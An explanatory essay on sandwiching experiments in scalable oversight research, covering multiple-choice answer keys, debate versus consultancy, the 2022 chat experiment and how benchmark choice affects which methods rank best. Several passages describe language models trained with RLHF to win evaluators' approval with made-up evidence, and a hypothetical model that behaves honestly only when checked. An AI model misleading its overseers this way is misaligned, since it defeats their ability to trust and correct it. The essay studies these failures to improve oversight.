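# Sandwiching Experiments and Their Reliance on Tasks with Expert-Verifiable Answers

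## How a sandwiching experiment works and why it came to use answer keys

A sandwiching experiment tests whether people can supervise an AI model on a task that the model does better than they do. The same kind of problem arises without AI when a business owner hires a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for but may be unable to tell whether the clauses achieve it. Anyone who takes specialist advice from a language model is in the same position. The problem is worse for developers who train models on human ratings, because a mistaken rating can teach the model to repeat the mistake. AI researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, meaning supervision that still works when a system's abilities reach or pass those of its supervisors.

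Suppose a person with no medical training asks a model about a rash and settles on some advice. To find out whether the person judged well, a researcher needs a better judgment to compare it with, and none exists for a task beyond everyone's ability. Sandwiching avoids this difficulty by using tasks that some people can do. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than an ordinary person but less reliable than an expert, lets the ordinary person work with the model, and brings in the expert only to mark the result.

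Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021 for tasks that have no answer key. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) set out a protocol and ran a simplified first trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, but they scored it against the stored answers to multiple-choice questions. Nearly all later experiments have done something similar.

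### Three roles and two loops

Sandwiching is named for the model's position between two groups of people, non-experts and experts. Bowman and colleagues describe the non-experts as people who understand the task and want it done well, but lack some skill or knowledge they need to do it reliably or to check the model's attempt. The experts have everything the task demands. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but performs clearly worse than the experts when simply asked for an answer.

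That condition depends on the difference between what a model can do and what it does by default. Under the protocol's definition, a model is capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as further training on a moderate number of good examples, would make it perform well. It is misaligned on the task if it is capable in this sense but does poorly when given a plain prompt. A model that lacks the knowledge altogether is no use for sandwiching, because no supervisor could elicit it.

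Cotra's example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could plausibly have given better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But when asked a plain question, it tended to imitate those strangers, because OpenAI had trained it to continue text from the internet. Bowman and colleagues add that such models have also memorized outdated and debunked research. The challenge is for non-clinicians to prompt or train the model until it gives only appropriate advice.

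While they do so, they may not use any expert help, including clinicians and the medical literature. Cotra, when discussing her proposal, agreed that no data from the experts should enter the training process. The rule is strict because the experiment stands in for a situation in which a future model knows more medicine than any clinician. There would be no textbook to check that model against, so a method that works only with a textbook would fail.

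The experiment has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts try something, look at how the model responds, and try again. They might put the same medical question in many different ways and accept only advice that the model gives every time and supports with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. This is an obvious first attempt, and Bowman and colleagues do not claim that it would always work. The inner loop ends when the non-experts are convinced that the model now behaves well. In the outer loop, the clinicians then review the model's advice for the first time and compare it with the advice of a model that they have carefully supervised themselves.

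In the outer loop, the researchers use the clinicians' verdict to revise the oversight method, then send the non-experts through the inner loop again. After enough rounds, the researchers should be able to say whether any method of the kind under study is good enough and, if none is, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do. The long-term aim is a method that lets people get the inner loop right at the first attempt, without an outside verdict. The non-experts' decision to stop is therefore part of the test. They have not solved the problem if they reach good advice but can't tell that it is good. They also fail if they stop early because a plausible error convinced them, which is the failure the experiment is designed to expose.

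### Tasks without a ready training signal

Health advice is what Cotra called a fuzzy task, one for which no algorithm or hand-written rule provides an adequate training signal. Her other examples included summarizing, writing stories and giving advice.

Cotra was interested in tasks where it is unclear how anyone would convey to the model what good performance is, so she set aside the board game Go despite machines' superhuman performance at it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, makes moves that top human players probably could not recognize as good, but nobody needs to supervise the moves. Every game ends in a win or a loss, and with enough training that signal is sufficient to draw out the system's full ability.

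Several of her rules of thumb for choosing projects follow from this. She wrote that a project without human feedback or demonstrations probably does not count, because a task that doesn't need them is probably not fuzzy enough. There should also be no existing dataset that demonstrates what people want. She also asked for tasks with practical value, because she thought a task nobody cares about was unlikely to pose a hard alignment problem.

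Cotra outlined three possible sandwiching experiments. In the first, software engineers would train a model to write short programs, and people who cannot code would then try to bring a model to the same standard. In the second, specialists in economics or physics would train a model to give long answers to questions in their field, and people who know very little about it would try to match that model. In the third, people fluent in both English and French would train a model to translate between them, and people fluent in only one of the languages would try to do the same. To help the non-experts, she suggested using models to explain technical terms or summarize papers, splitting a problem among many people, and having the model explain more simply what it is doing. Researchers would also have to learn how to train the human workers and separate their good judgments from noise.

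These examples include question-answering, so Cotra did not object to it in itself. A long answer about inflation can mislead even if every sentence is accurate, so an expert has to judge it as a whole. But in a footnote, she considered organizing the whole research area around getting language models to answer questions honestly, and she was not convinced. That focus would rule out projects such as non-coders training a coding model. She also worried that the word "honesty" would steer people toward harmful lies that are fairly easy to detect, at the expense of cases where the model outperforms the humans. Later experiments still moved considerably toward that focus, partly because of what a sandwiching experiment needs before it can start.

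### From experts to stored labels

A researcher planning a sandwiching experiment needs four things. The first is an aligned metric, a way of scoring the outcome that tracks what people actually want from the task, using experts or some other source of truth. The second is a model that can outperform the labelers, the people whose judgments will guide it. Training a copy of the model directly on the aligned metric is one way to check this, though it can be expensive. The third is headroom, meaning that obvious methods, such as training on the labelers' ratings, should fall well short of the best achievable performance, mainly because they train the model toward the wrong objective. Ideally, larger models do no better on the task, since that makes it clear that a lack of capability isn't the problem. The fourth is a natural plan of attack, a fairly simple method with a real chance of beating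 the baseline.

One early proposal met these demands unevenly. Labelers would answer questions about a long document, but each could see only a snippet of about 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The plan was to train one model to check whether a snippet supports an answer, another to find the best snippet, and another to choose the answer with the best support. The researcher who proposed it rated the metric five out of five, because people who read the whole document can say whether an answer is right. The plan of attack got a four. The model got a three because it would outperform people only under an artificial restriction, and headroom got a two because simply using a bigger model would probably improve the results.

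Fuzzy tasks, by contrast, tend to have a real gap to close but no easy way to measure whether anyone has closed it. Experimenters need a metric to report a result, and a task that comes with an answer key provides one.

Bowman and colleagues used what they called a relaxation of Cotra's design. They chose multiple-choice questions from existing test sets and scored participants against the stored answers, with no expert involved at test time. This way, nobody has to recruit or pay specialists, and scoring is immediate. The researchers acknowledge that this measures success less precisely, because without experts it is harder to establish the best performance an expert could have gotten from the model. An answer key also provides less information than an expert's review. A clinician might find the model's advice correct in general but dangerous for a diabetic, whereas a key shows only which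 option is correct, and is sometimes wrong. The most serious drawback is that only tasks with settled answers qualify. Their paper lists this among its limitations and describes the setting of unambiguous multiple-choice questions as controlled and relatively unrealistic.

The same experiment also relaxed the design by leaving the model unchanged. Cotra had wanted non-experts to train the model, but here they could only chat with it, so they produced a set of answers instead of a better-behaved model. This spared the researchers a training run and the many judgments it would have required. Bowman and colleagues argue that success under this restriction is nearly as good as success under the full design, because the answers could later serve as training data. A failure is less informative, because the restriction excludes every method that inspects or retrains the model.

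The argument about training data is slightly too optimistic. If the non-experts' remaining errors follow a pattern, a model trained on their answers may learn it, and an experiment that stops once the answers are collected cannot show whether it would. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also did not train their models, and they concede that such results give little evidence of how well a method would work for training.

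In a further departure, Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question. They wanted participants to discover which strategies worked, and they judged the questions too diverse to teach them much subject matter. But with this feedback, participants no longer had to decide unaided when a method had become reliable enough, which is what the inner loop is supposed to test. For follow-up work, they planned to let participants practice on a different task.

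In the trial, people using the model scored higher than both the model alone and people working unaided. The team intended both relaxations for early research and expected to remove them as it became clearer which techniques showed promise. Two years later, Kenton and colleagues kept both and added a third, replacing the non-expert people with weaker models.

### Ways to make a non-expert

The most direct way to find non-experts is to recruit people who do not know the subject. Bowman and colleagues did this with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions largely from practice tests for high-school, undergraduate and professional exams. Many of the questions require specialized knowledge, but researchers still need to check that participants lack it. One of the five MMLU participants answered 84% of the questions correctly without help, compared with 57% for the other four, and beat the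 model's best result. The researchers excluded that person's data because a participant who outperforms the model does not count as a non-expert for the experiment. They acknowledged that the exclusion makes it harder to notice when the model's assistance does not help at all.

A time limit can make a non-expert of a competent reader. QuALITY is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. An educated adult who has read the story can answer them. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes, so participants had to depend on the model, which had the full text, to find what was relevant. (They excluded an unusually fast reader here too.)

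Other researchers withhold the story. In much of the work on debate, the overseer sees only short quotations that the models select, and software confirms that each quotation occurs in the text. This creates an information gap, which would largely disappear if the overseer could read the story. A skill gap remains even when the overseer and model see the same material, because the overseer lacks knowledge or reasoning ability. Time limits fall somewhere between the two, since the overseer has the text but not enough time to read it.

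Kenton and colleagues argue that the eventual gap between people and superhuman AI will probably extend to mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, and that experiments should ideally include such gaps. They ran two versions of GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult graduate-level science questions. In one version the arguing models had an article explaining the answer and the overseer did not, while in the other nobody had an article.

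In artificial sandwiching, a weaker language model takes the place of the human overseer. An experiment with people usually takes several weeks to set up, and a participant may spend tens of minutes on a single question. When models fill both roles, researchers can test a new version of a method within hours. Kenton and colleagues used models as judges because it was cheaper and faster. In their main experiments, models such as GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B judged arguments by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger Google model from 2024. The study used about five million model calls across nine tasks, a scale that would be infeasible with human judges.

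Artificial sandwiching gives researchers no practice in working with real people, and Cotra had said that a project without humans probably does not count. Another problem is that a small and a large version of the same assistant differ in ability but may not differ meaningfully in their goals. If they don't, the small model does best by accepting whatever the large one says, and the experiment no longer tests oversight. Experimenters therefore have to introduce a conflict, usually by instructing the stronger model to argue for a wrong answer some of the time.

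### Debate, consultancy and the two basic scores

Debate builds that conflict into the method. Two models argue for opposing answers, and the overseer, called the judge in this setting, chooses between them. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in a wrong answer alone will recognize it once an equally able opponent points it out. In the standard version that Kenton and colleagues used, the debaters exchange arguments over three rounds. Each model reasons privately before it writes, and the judge reads only the arguments.

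The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge for a single answer and the judge may question it. The experimenter assigns the answer so that the consultant is correct in 50% of cases (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). Kenton and colleagues do this by running every question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for a wrong one. When there are two options, a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores exactly 50%, which is no better than guessing. This setup simulates a bad case of training on human feedback, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

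*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. In everyday use, though, nobody orders the model to defend a wrong answer half the time. Open consultancy drops the assignment and lets the model choose which answer to argue for. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats open consultancy as the cleaner baseline, because a consultant with an assigned position may have to defend an answer it would not endorse, which makes consultancy look artificially weak. The 2022 chat experiment was close to open consultancy, since participants questioned a model that was free to give its own view. In open consultancy, a judge who always agrees scores exactly as well as the model does alone, so with a strong model the score can be very good even though the judge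 has contributed nothing. Debate also has an open form, in which one debater picks its answer and the other must oppose it.

Experimenters mostly report accuracy, the share of questions on which the overseer's final decision matches the answer key. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) contends that this is the wrong metric from an alignment perspective, but it remains the common currency of the field. Taken alone, an accuracy figure does not reveal how much room for improvement there was. A result of 75% is poor if unaided people reach 74% and respectable if they reach 50%. A second score therefore sets the gain against the distance to expert level:

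share of the gap closed = (assisted − baseline) / (expert − baseline)

A value of 0 means that the method added nothing, and 1 means that the assisted non-experts matched the experts. A negative value means that assistance made people worse. On MMLU, Bowman and colleagues report 57.2% for people alone, 75.4% for people with the model and 90% for experts, so the method closed 18.2 of 32.8 points, or about 55% of the gap. The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the model's best score without people, 65.6%, the share falls to about 40%. The expert figure is also uncertain. The benchmark's creators supposed that a committee of experts would reach that level, but nobody measured expert performance on the questions these participants answered. If the true level were 85%, the method would have closed about 65% of the gap between people alone and experts.

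## The case for testing oversight on questions with known answers

Researchers who favor answer keys accept an uncertain figure for expert performance because they think having no key is worse. Without a key, the main evidence that an oversight method worked is the overseer's own impression, and an overseer can be confident but wrong. In the discussion of Cotra's proposal, one reader predicted that the most likely failure would be a system that looks good to its human supervisors without being good. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for. Bowman and colleagues similarly value sandwiching because experts can catch a mistake before it has consequences in the outside world.

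In an experiment in *Confirmation bias*, participants read long answers from an early version of GPT-4 and could then research the questions online. After doing so, they were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers could see this because they had the correct answers. If they had measured only confidence, they might have concluded that online research was a good safeguard.

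Answer keys also make experiments cheaper and easier to repeat. Three to five people, working without a time limit, settled the correct answer to each QuALITY question, and later teams can reuse those answers. If every study hired its own experts, a higher score might come from a better method or from more lenient experts. A shared test set rules out the second explanation, and its users can also help correct it. Bowman and colleagues found recurring formatting errors in MMLU during their pilots, and the benchmark's maintainers fixed the most systematic ones.

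### The 2022 chat experiment

Bowman and colleagues wanted to know whether the most obvious method, talking to the model, would help people at all. They used an assistant with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which was much weaker than current systems, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. The AI company Anthropic had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

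Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruited ten people, five for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. This order could understate the assistant's benefit, because any gain from practice would raise the unassisted scores. Participants weren't paid more for correct answers, though the researchers thought everyone made a serious effort.

On MMLU, the chat window started empty and participants decided what to ask. On QuALITY, the assistant had already received the story, and participants had five minutes. They could reset the conversation at any time, which helped because the assistant tended to stay consistent with its earlier mistakes. For each question, they chose one of four options and stated how confident they were.

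Conversations on MMLU averaged 10.9 turns and two resets per question. Many participants asked for definitions and single facts before they asked about the question as a whole, and one wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers." Others presented each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the assistant between questions to check whether its answers were consistent. On QuALITY, where time was short, participants asked for quotations and then searched the story for them. They found the assistant less helpful on questions of interpretation.

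| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, plain question | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best condition | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, pooled vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert figure | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best model-only condition, the assistant wrote out its reasoning 20 times and based its answer on the version a reward model scored highest. On MMLU, its prompt also included five example questions with correct answers, which made this baseline slightly stronger than it could be without expert help. People using the model still beat it by about ten points on both tasks.

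On QuALITY, the share of the gap closed between the best model condition and experts is (76.8 − 66.9) / (93.5 − 66.9), or about 37%, close to the 40% for MMLU. The 93.5% expert figure is more reliable than the MMLU estimate because it is a published result for readers without a time limit. However, an "expert" on QuALITY is only someone who has had time to read the story.

The experiment was also small. With 100 questions, the standard error of one person's score is about four percentage points at this level of accuracy. The four participants counted in each result all answered the same questions, so averaging their scores removes only part of that uncertainty. A ten-point lead is probably real, but the difference between 37% and 40% is only weak evidence of a real gap.

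### What participants could not see

Working with the assistant raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. On QuALITY this was an improvement, because unassisted participants had been underconfident and assisted participants were about as accurate as they thought. On MMLU they went from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident. Bowman and colleagues found that calibration error, the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but doubled from 6 to 12 on MMLU. Without the answer key, neither the participants nor the researchers could have known where the added confidence was justified.

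The most confident answers included many errors. The researchers pooled the participants' votes, giving more weight to confident ones. The pooled vote reached maximum confidence on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and 81% of those answers were right. On QuALITY it did so on 89 questions, and 88% were right. These maximum-confidence answers included about 16 of the 22 pooled errors on MMLU and 11 of the 14 on QuALITY. A supervisor who rechecked only the answers below maximum confidence would have missed roughly three-quarters of the errors.

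Pooling itself explains some of this. The method multiplies the participants' probabilities as if each person had judged independently. Four people who each favor the same option with 60% confidence would together come out above 99%. But they weren't independent, because they had all consulted the same assistant. The MMLU scores fit that explanation. Pooling raised the accuracy of unassisted people by 8.8 points and that of assisted people by only 2.6, which suggests that the assistant led several of them into the same errors. (On QuALITY, pooling helped assisted people much more, perhaps because they had asked about different parts of the story.)

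One example shows how a careful person could go wrong. The question was which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The participant used the true-or-false technique, with a fresh conversation for each option. The assistant rejected the laissez-faire style, saying that the most productive group had a democratic leader, and then rejected the authoritarian style. The participant chose "democratic," but the correct answer was "authoritarian." The assistant's last reply had contradicted the earlier one by ranking a "participative" style above the democratic one, but the participant either missed this or didn't think it mattered.

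### The excluded participants and the revealed answers

The human scores in the table exclude two participants, one who scored 84% unassisted on MMLU and a fast reader who scored 89% on QuALITY, where the others averaged 49%. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The researchers could not completely rule out cheating, but thought the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading.

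If the two excluded people had been included, the unassisted averages would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. Excluding them therefore makes the improvement over unassisted people look larger, unless they also gained a lot from the assistant. The comparison with the best model condition is less affected because it doesn't depend on the unassisted scores.

Excluding strong participants was reasonable for a sandwiching experiment, but it narrows the conclusion. The experiment suggests that conversation helps people who do worse than the model, but it doesn't show whether the model would help a better-informed person or talk them out of correct answers. The researchers also needed the answer key to identify the strong participants. A team supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer couldn't identify its strong overseers this way.

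Revealing the correct answer after each question is also a problem because participants may learn from the feedback. Bowman and colleagues found an average gain of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of participants' assisted work, with five of the eight participants improving. This is some evidence that the feedback taught them little, but comparing halves would miss anything they learned in the first ten or twenty questions. Participants reported learning to trust the assistant's facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, and seeing the answers presumably helped them do so.

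Participants also learned from the QuALITY instructions that the assistant would get less than three-quarters of the questions right if they simply asked it for the answer. That estimate could only have come from questions with known answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who know a model's track record than about people who have to judge a model without one.

Bowman and colleagues wrote that their results were not strong enough to justify using the method when the stakes are high. They considered it more important to have shown that researchers can study oversight on existing datasets. A later reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* attributes part of the gain to knowledge that participants already had and the model lacked. Critics could do that reanalysis because every answer in the data had a score.

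### When approval rises and correctness does not

An answer key is most useful when a method appears to succeed but has failed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing how often people approved a model's output with how often the output was correct, before and after RLHF. If training improves a model, both rates should rise.

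The first task used QuALITY with two options per question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, chose an option and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the story and had three minutes to decide. The second task used APPS, a benchmark of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The team drew 250 questions per task, and the evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

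For question-answering, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated human judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. The other was more general and learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' responses. For programming, a program earned its reward by passing the problem's two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so two easy tests roughly matched what people would check.

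| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how much more convincing the wrong outputs became. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, where random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

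Careless evaluators are unlikely to explain the rise in error rates. Wen and colleagues had already dropped ten of the 45 people they recruited for question-answering after a practice round, especially those who agreed blindly with the model. The programmers spent slightly more time on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting.

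The evaluators' comments and the outputs suggest how this happened. On QuALITY, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. In programming, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which many wrong programs passed. One evaluator was completely confident in a program that passed all four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the benchmark.

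In a control run, the researchers rewarded the models for true correctness. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less. Since the training procedure was otherwise the same, this suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

The team also tested a method that doesn't rely on human judgment: a probe, which is a small program used to detect bad output from a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the team's probe did little better than chance on the models in this study. A developer who relied on approval ratings and a probe would have been falsely reassured by both.

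No one in this study had an AI assistant, so it tests ordinary human rating and doesn't show whether debate or critique would have helped. This matters little for the argument about answer keys, because a developer who saw only the ratings would have recorded an improvement of 6 to 14 points. Wen and colleagues add that spot checks might not reveal the problem either, because the developers doing them are also human.

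### A dispute over the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since challenged the claim that these were the effects of normal training. The three researchers examined the code and found two serious problems in the QuALITY task. The reward model was given the question, the options and the argument but not the story, so it could not determine which answers were correct. The model being trained was given the story, but the code cut it off so early that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model can still learn to sound convincing under these conditions, even though it can't learn to be right. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

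Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer version of Llama and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a final accuracy of about 50% in the original setup. To separate the causes, they also ran the newer model with the original restrictions. It learned little, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original result therefore depended on the model as well as on the missing text.

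Their evidence has limits too. They repeated one of the three settings, but not the human evaluation. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, though the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

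A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power for long ones. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text. This second defense is not very convincing, because the human evaluators in the same study did have the story, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

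The critique considerably weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces misleading models, at least for question-answering, but the human measurements still stand. Whatever made the trained models persuasive, evaluators approved more wrong answers from them, and this could not be detected from the approval ratings alone. The critics also needed QuALITY's answer key to find that accuracy rose to 72%. They could compute that figure without hiring anyone, whereas the original human evaluation had taken 150 hours.

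### From just below expert level to just above it

Answer keys exist only for questions that someone can already answer, while oversight research is supposed to prepare for models that know more than any expert. Cotra argued in 2021 that tools tested on such questions might still work for those models. Suppose researchers build tools that help less capable people match the judgments of more capable ones, without using the experts' knowledge to build them, and similar tools work in several domains and for people at several levels of ability. She saw no particular reason why such tools would stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. Researchers might therefore be able to do most of the research while experts can still check the results.

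The argument is plausible because non-experts cannot tell when a model passes expert level. Someone with no medical training, for example, is far behind both a model slightly worse than the best doctor in the world and one slightly better. If a method helps this person supervise the first model, there is little apparent reason for it to fail on the second. Cotra called the approach promising but did not claim a proof. How much experiments with answer keys support the argument depends on whether they meet her conditions.

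The 2022 chat experiment meets them only in part. Participants saw the answers, so expert knowledge entered the process. Bowman and colleagues note that such multiple-choice questions are fairly common on the web, so the assistant had to some extent been trained on the task and had probably absorbed expert knowledge too. A model that surpasses experts would have to be right about things no expert has written down.

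The results on MMLU and QuALITY were similar, which is mildly encouraging for the condition about domains, but both tasks consisted of multiple-choice questions. The condition about levels of ability has the least support, because the researchers removed the strongest participant from each group and so lost most of the variation needed to test it. Researchers could test it better by recruiting people at several known levels of ability and measuring whether the benefit persists as the gap between them and the model grows. *Confirmation bias* similarly urges researchers to test whether methods keep working as problems get harder and models become more capable.

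A method that passed such a test might still fail for a reason that has little to do with ability. In Wen and colleagues' study, training did not make the models better at their tasks. The evaluators had as much time as before, but they approved many more wrong outputs because training had rewarded the models for winning approval. A method could therefore work at every level of ability and still fail once developers train a model against it. Researchers who have an answer key can check for this by training the model on the overseers' judgments and then scoring its answers, which the 2022 experiment did not do.

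The 2022 experiment doesn't support the conclusion that each generation of models can help people align the next one, though some optimists have gone further than Cotra and read it that way. Its model was below expert level, and nobody had trained it to resist oversight. Repeating the process over many generations would also require each step to be very reliable. If each step had an independent 95% chance of working, ten steps in a row would all succeed only about 60% of the time.

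The argument is weakest for a model that behaves well only when people can check its work. Cotra acknowledged that sandwiching might not address this problem until late. A model that could recognize benchmark questions might answer them honestly and mislead people elsewhere, so its good record on questions with known answers would be weak evidence of how it answers others. The limit of expert knowledge would matter a great deal for such a model, because experts can't check answers beyond it. Cotra thought milder forms of this behavior would likely appear first in models too weak to do catastrophic harm, so researchers could study it while they could still verify the answers.

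## The case that checkable tasks favor the wrong oversight methods

Answer keys let researchers detect when a method wins people's approval without making them more accurate. Researchers also use the keys to choose between methods, which is harder to defend because the method that does best on questions with known answers may not be the best one for the tasks where people most need help, such as judging open-ended research.

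The argument is that tasks with answer keys tend to share features that help some oversight methods more than others, and that the tasks for which people most need oversight often lack those features. If so, methods may rank differently on a benchmark than they would on the tasks that most need oversight.

One of these features is a single right answer. It makes consistency checks more useful, because an overseer can ask the same question in several ways and distrust a model whose answer changes. When several answers are defensible, as with advice on how to word a difficult letter, a changed answer may not indicate an error. Listed options also help, because the overseer doesn't have to think up possibilities and each model in a debate has a ready-made side. Some participants in the 2022 chat experiment relied on the list when they presented each option as a separate true-or-false question.

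A short piece of evidence, such as one sentence in a story, also settles many benchmark questions. This favors any method that shows the overseer that evidence. Finally, benchmark questions often resemble the model's training data. The model's help is likely to be better on such questions, so methods that rely heavily on it will look stronger than they would on unfamiliar work.

The claim that important tasks lack these features is true partly by definition. If developers can easily check an answer, they can train the model directly on the result and hardly need an overseer. Cotra set aside Go for this reason in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She also advised researchers to look for difficult problems, whereas a business would prefer tasks where imitating people is good enough or a hard-coded signal works fairly well. A researcher who picks a task because it has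 an answer key is choosing somewhat as a business would.

But some important tasks are checkable. In the discussion of Cotra's post, one commenter doubted that a model could propose a room-temperature superconductor that looked right to people but didn't work. The commenter thought that looking good and working are closely related in mathematics, physics and chemistry, but worried more about biology and social problems. A laboratory that wants help only with superconductors might learn a lot from a benchmark.

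Whether a task's features change how oversight methods rank is an empirical question. Lower scores on open-ended tasks would not be enough to show this, because the best method could still be the best. Scores have to drop so unevenly that the ranking changes. Researchers could refute the argument by running the same methods on tasks that differ in these features, including tasks with long answers that experts grade, and finding that the same method consistently performs best. Debate's results vary by task, but that doesn't show whether another method ever outperforms it. A defender of the argument could still claim that the ranking changes on tasks that even experts judge badly, which these experiments can't test. That claim would be much less convincing if the ranking had held on all other tasks.

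*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of ways to make AI agents reliable, describes a real case of this problem. Process reward models score each step of another model's reasoning, and the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and coding. They do well in mathematics when someone can verify each step separately. Open-ended work by AI agents often has no verified labels for each step, so the review considers it premature to rank process reward models against debate for that work, though nobody has shown that debate would do better.

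### A hypothetical reversal

Suppose a researcher compares two oversight methods, X and Y, and scores each by how often the overseer reaches the right decision. The numbers in this example are made up.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with short, decisive evidence | 90% | 78% |
| Questions that need broad judgment | 55% | 70% |
| Work with 30% evidence questions and 70% judgment questions | 65.5% | 72.4% |

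Suppose a benchmark contains only questions with short, decisive evidence. Oversight method X scores 90 on it and method Y scores 78, so a researcher picks X. But such questions make up only 30% of the real work. The other 70% requires judgment, and there X scores 55 and Y scores 70. Across all the work, X scores 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 55 = 65.5, and Y scores 0.3 × 78 + 0.7 × 70 = 72.4. The researcher has picked the worse method, even though the answer key and the scoring were correct.

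X leads by 12 points on evidence questions and trails by 15 on judgment questions, so the two methods tie when evidence questions make up 15/27 of the work, or about 56%. Above that share, X is the better choice. A larger benchmark of the same kind wouldn't help the researcher notice the problem. With 100 questions, a 12-point lead might still be partly luck, but with 10,000 the researcher would be almost certain that X is better and just as wrong about the real work.

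X could also stay ahead of Y. If Y scored only 50% on judgment questions, X would win on the mixed work by 65.5% to 58.4%. The benchmark would then have ranked the methods correctly but badly overstated X's accuracy. A developer who expected one wrong decision in ten would get more than one in three.

A benchmark could correct for this by including both kinds of question and weighting them by how common they are in practice. This requires judgment questions with known right answers. The example assumes scores of 55% and 70% on the judgment questions, but nobody could measure those scores on the hardest ones.

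Bowman and colleagues held that incremental progress with answer keys is still progress on the general problem. That is true if methods that score better on a benchmark also score better elsewhere. In the example, switching from Y to X raises the benchmark score by 12 points but lowers the score on the real work by about 7.

### What participants noticed in 2022

The chat experiment, in which people using the model beat both the model alone and their own unaided scores, provides some early evidence that the kind of question matters. On QuALITY, participants found the assistant more helpful with factual questions than with interpretive ones. One participant noticed that the assistant tended to invent things or "latch on to very weak concepts in the text" when a question asked for the story's message or why someone might not want to live on its planet, a problem that got worse as questions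 became more open.

The techniques that worked on factual questions suggest why. Participants could search the story for the assistant's quotations. Its paraphrases often mentioned something distinctive, such as a radium gun or the planet Jupiter, and participants searched for that too. They also built confirmed facts into their next question. Asking why a character was not at a party worked better than asking whether he was there. All of these techniques need a fact stated somewhere in the text. A story's message may depend on the whole story, so there is no phrase to search for, and participants had only five minutes.

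Similarly, one participant in the MMLU group wrote that, apart from mathematics, the assistant seemed to do best when "there is only one answer" to a question.

This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from the notes and conversations of a few people. Bowman and colleagues reported accuracy only for each task as a whole, so the size of the difference between factual and interpretive questions is unknown. Participants also used only one method, so their comments support the claim that a method's usefulness depends on the question but can't show that another method would have done better on the interpretive ones. Researchers could test this with fairly little work by labeling QuALITY's questions as factual or interpretive and comparing several methods on each kind, since the answer key covers both.

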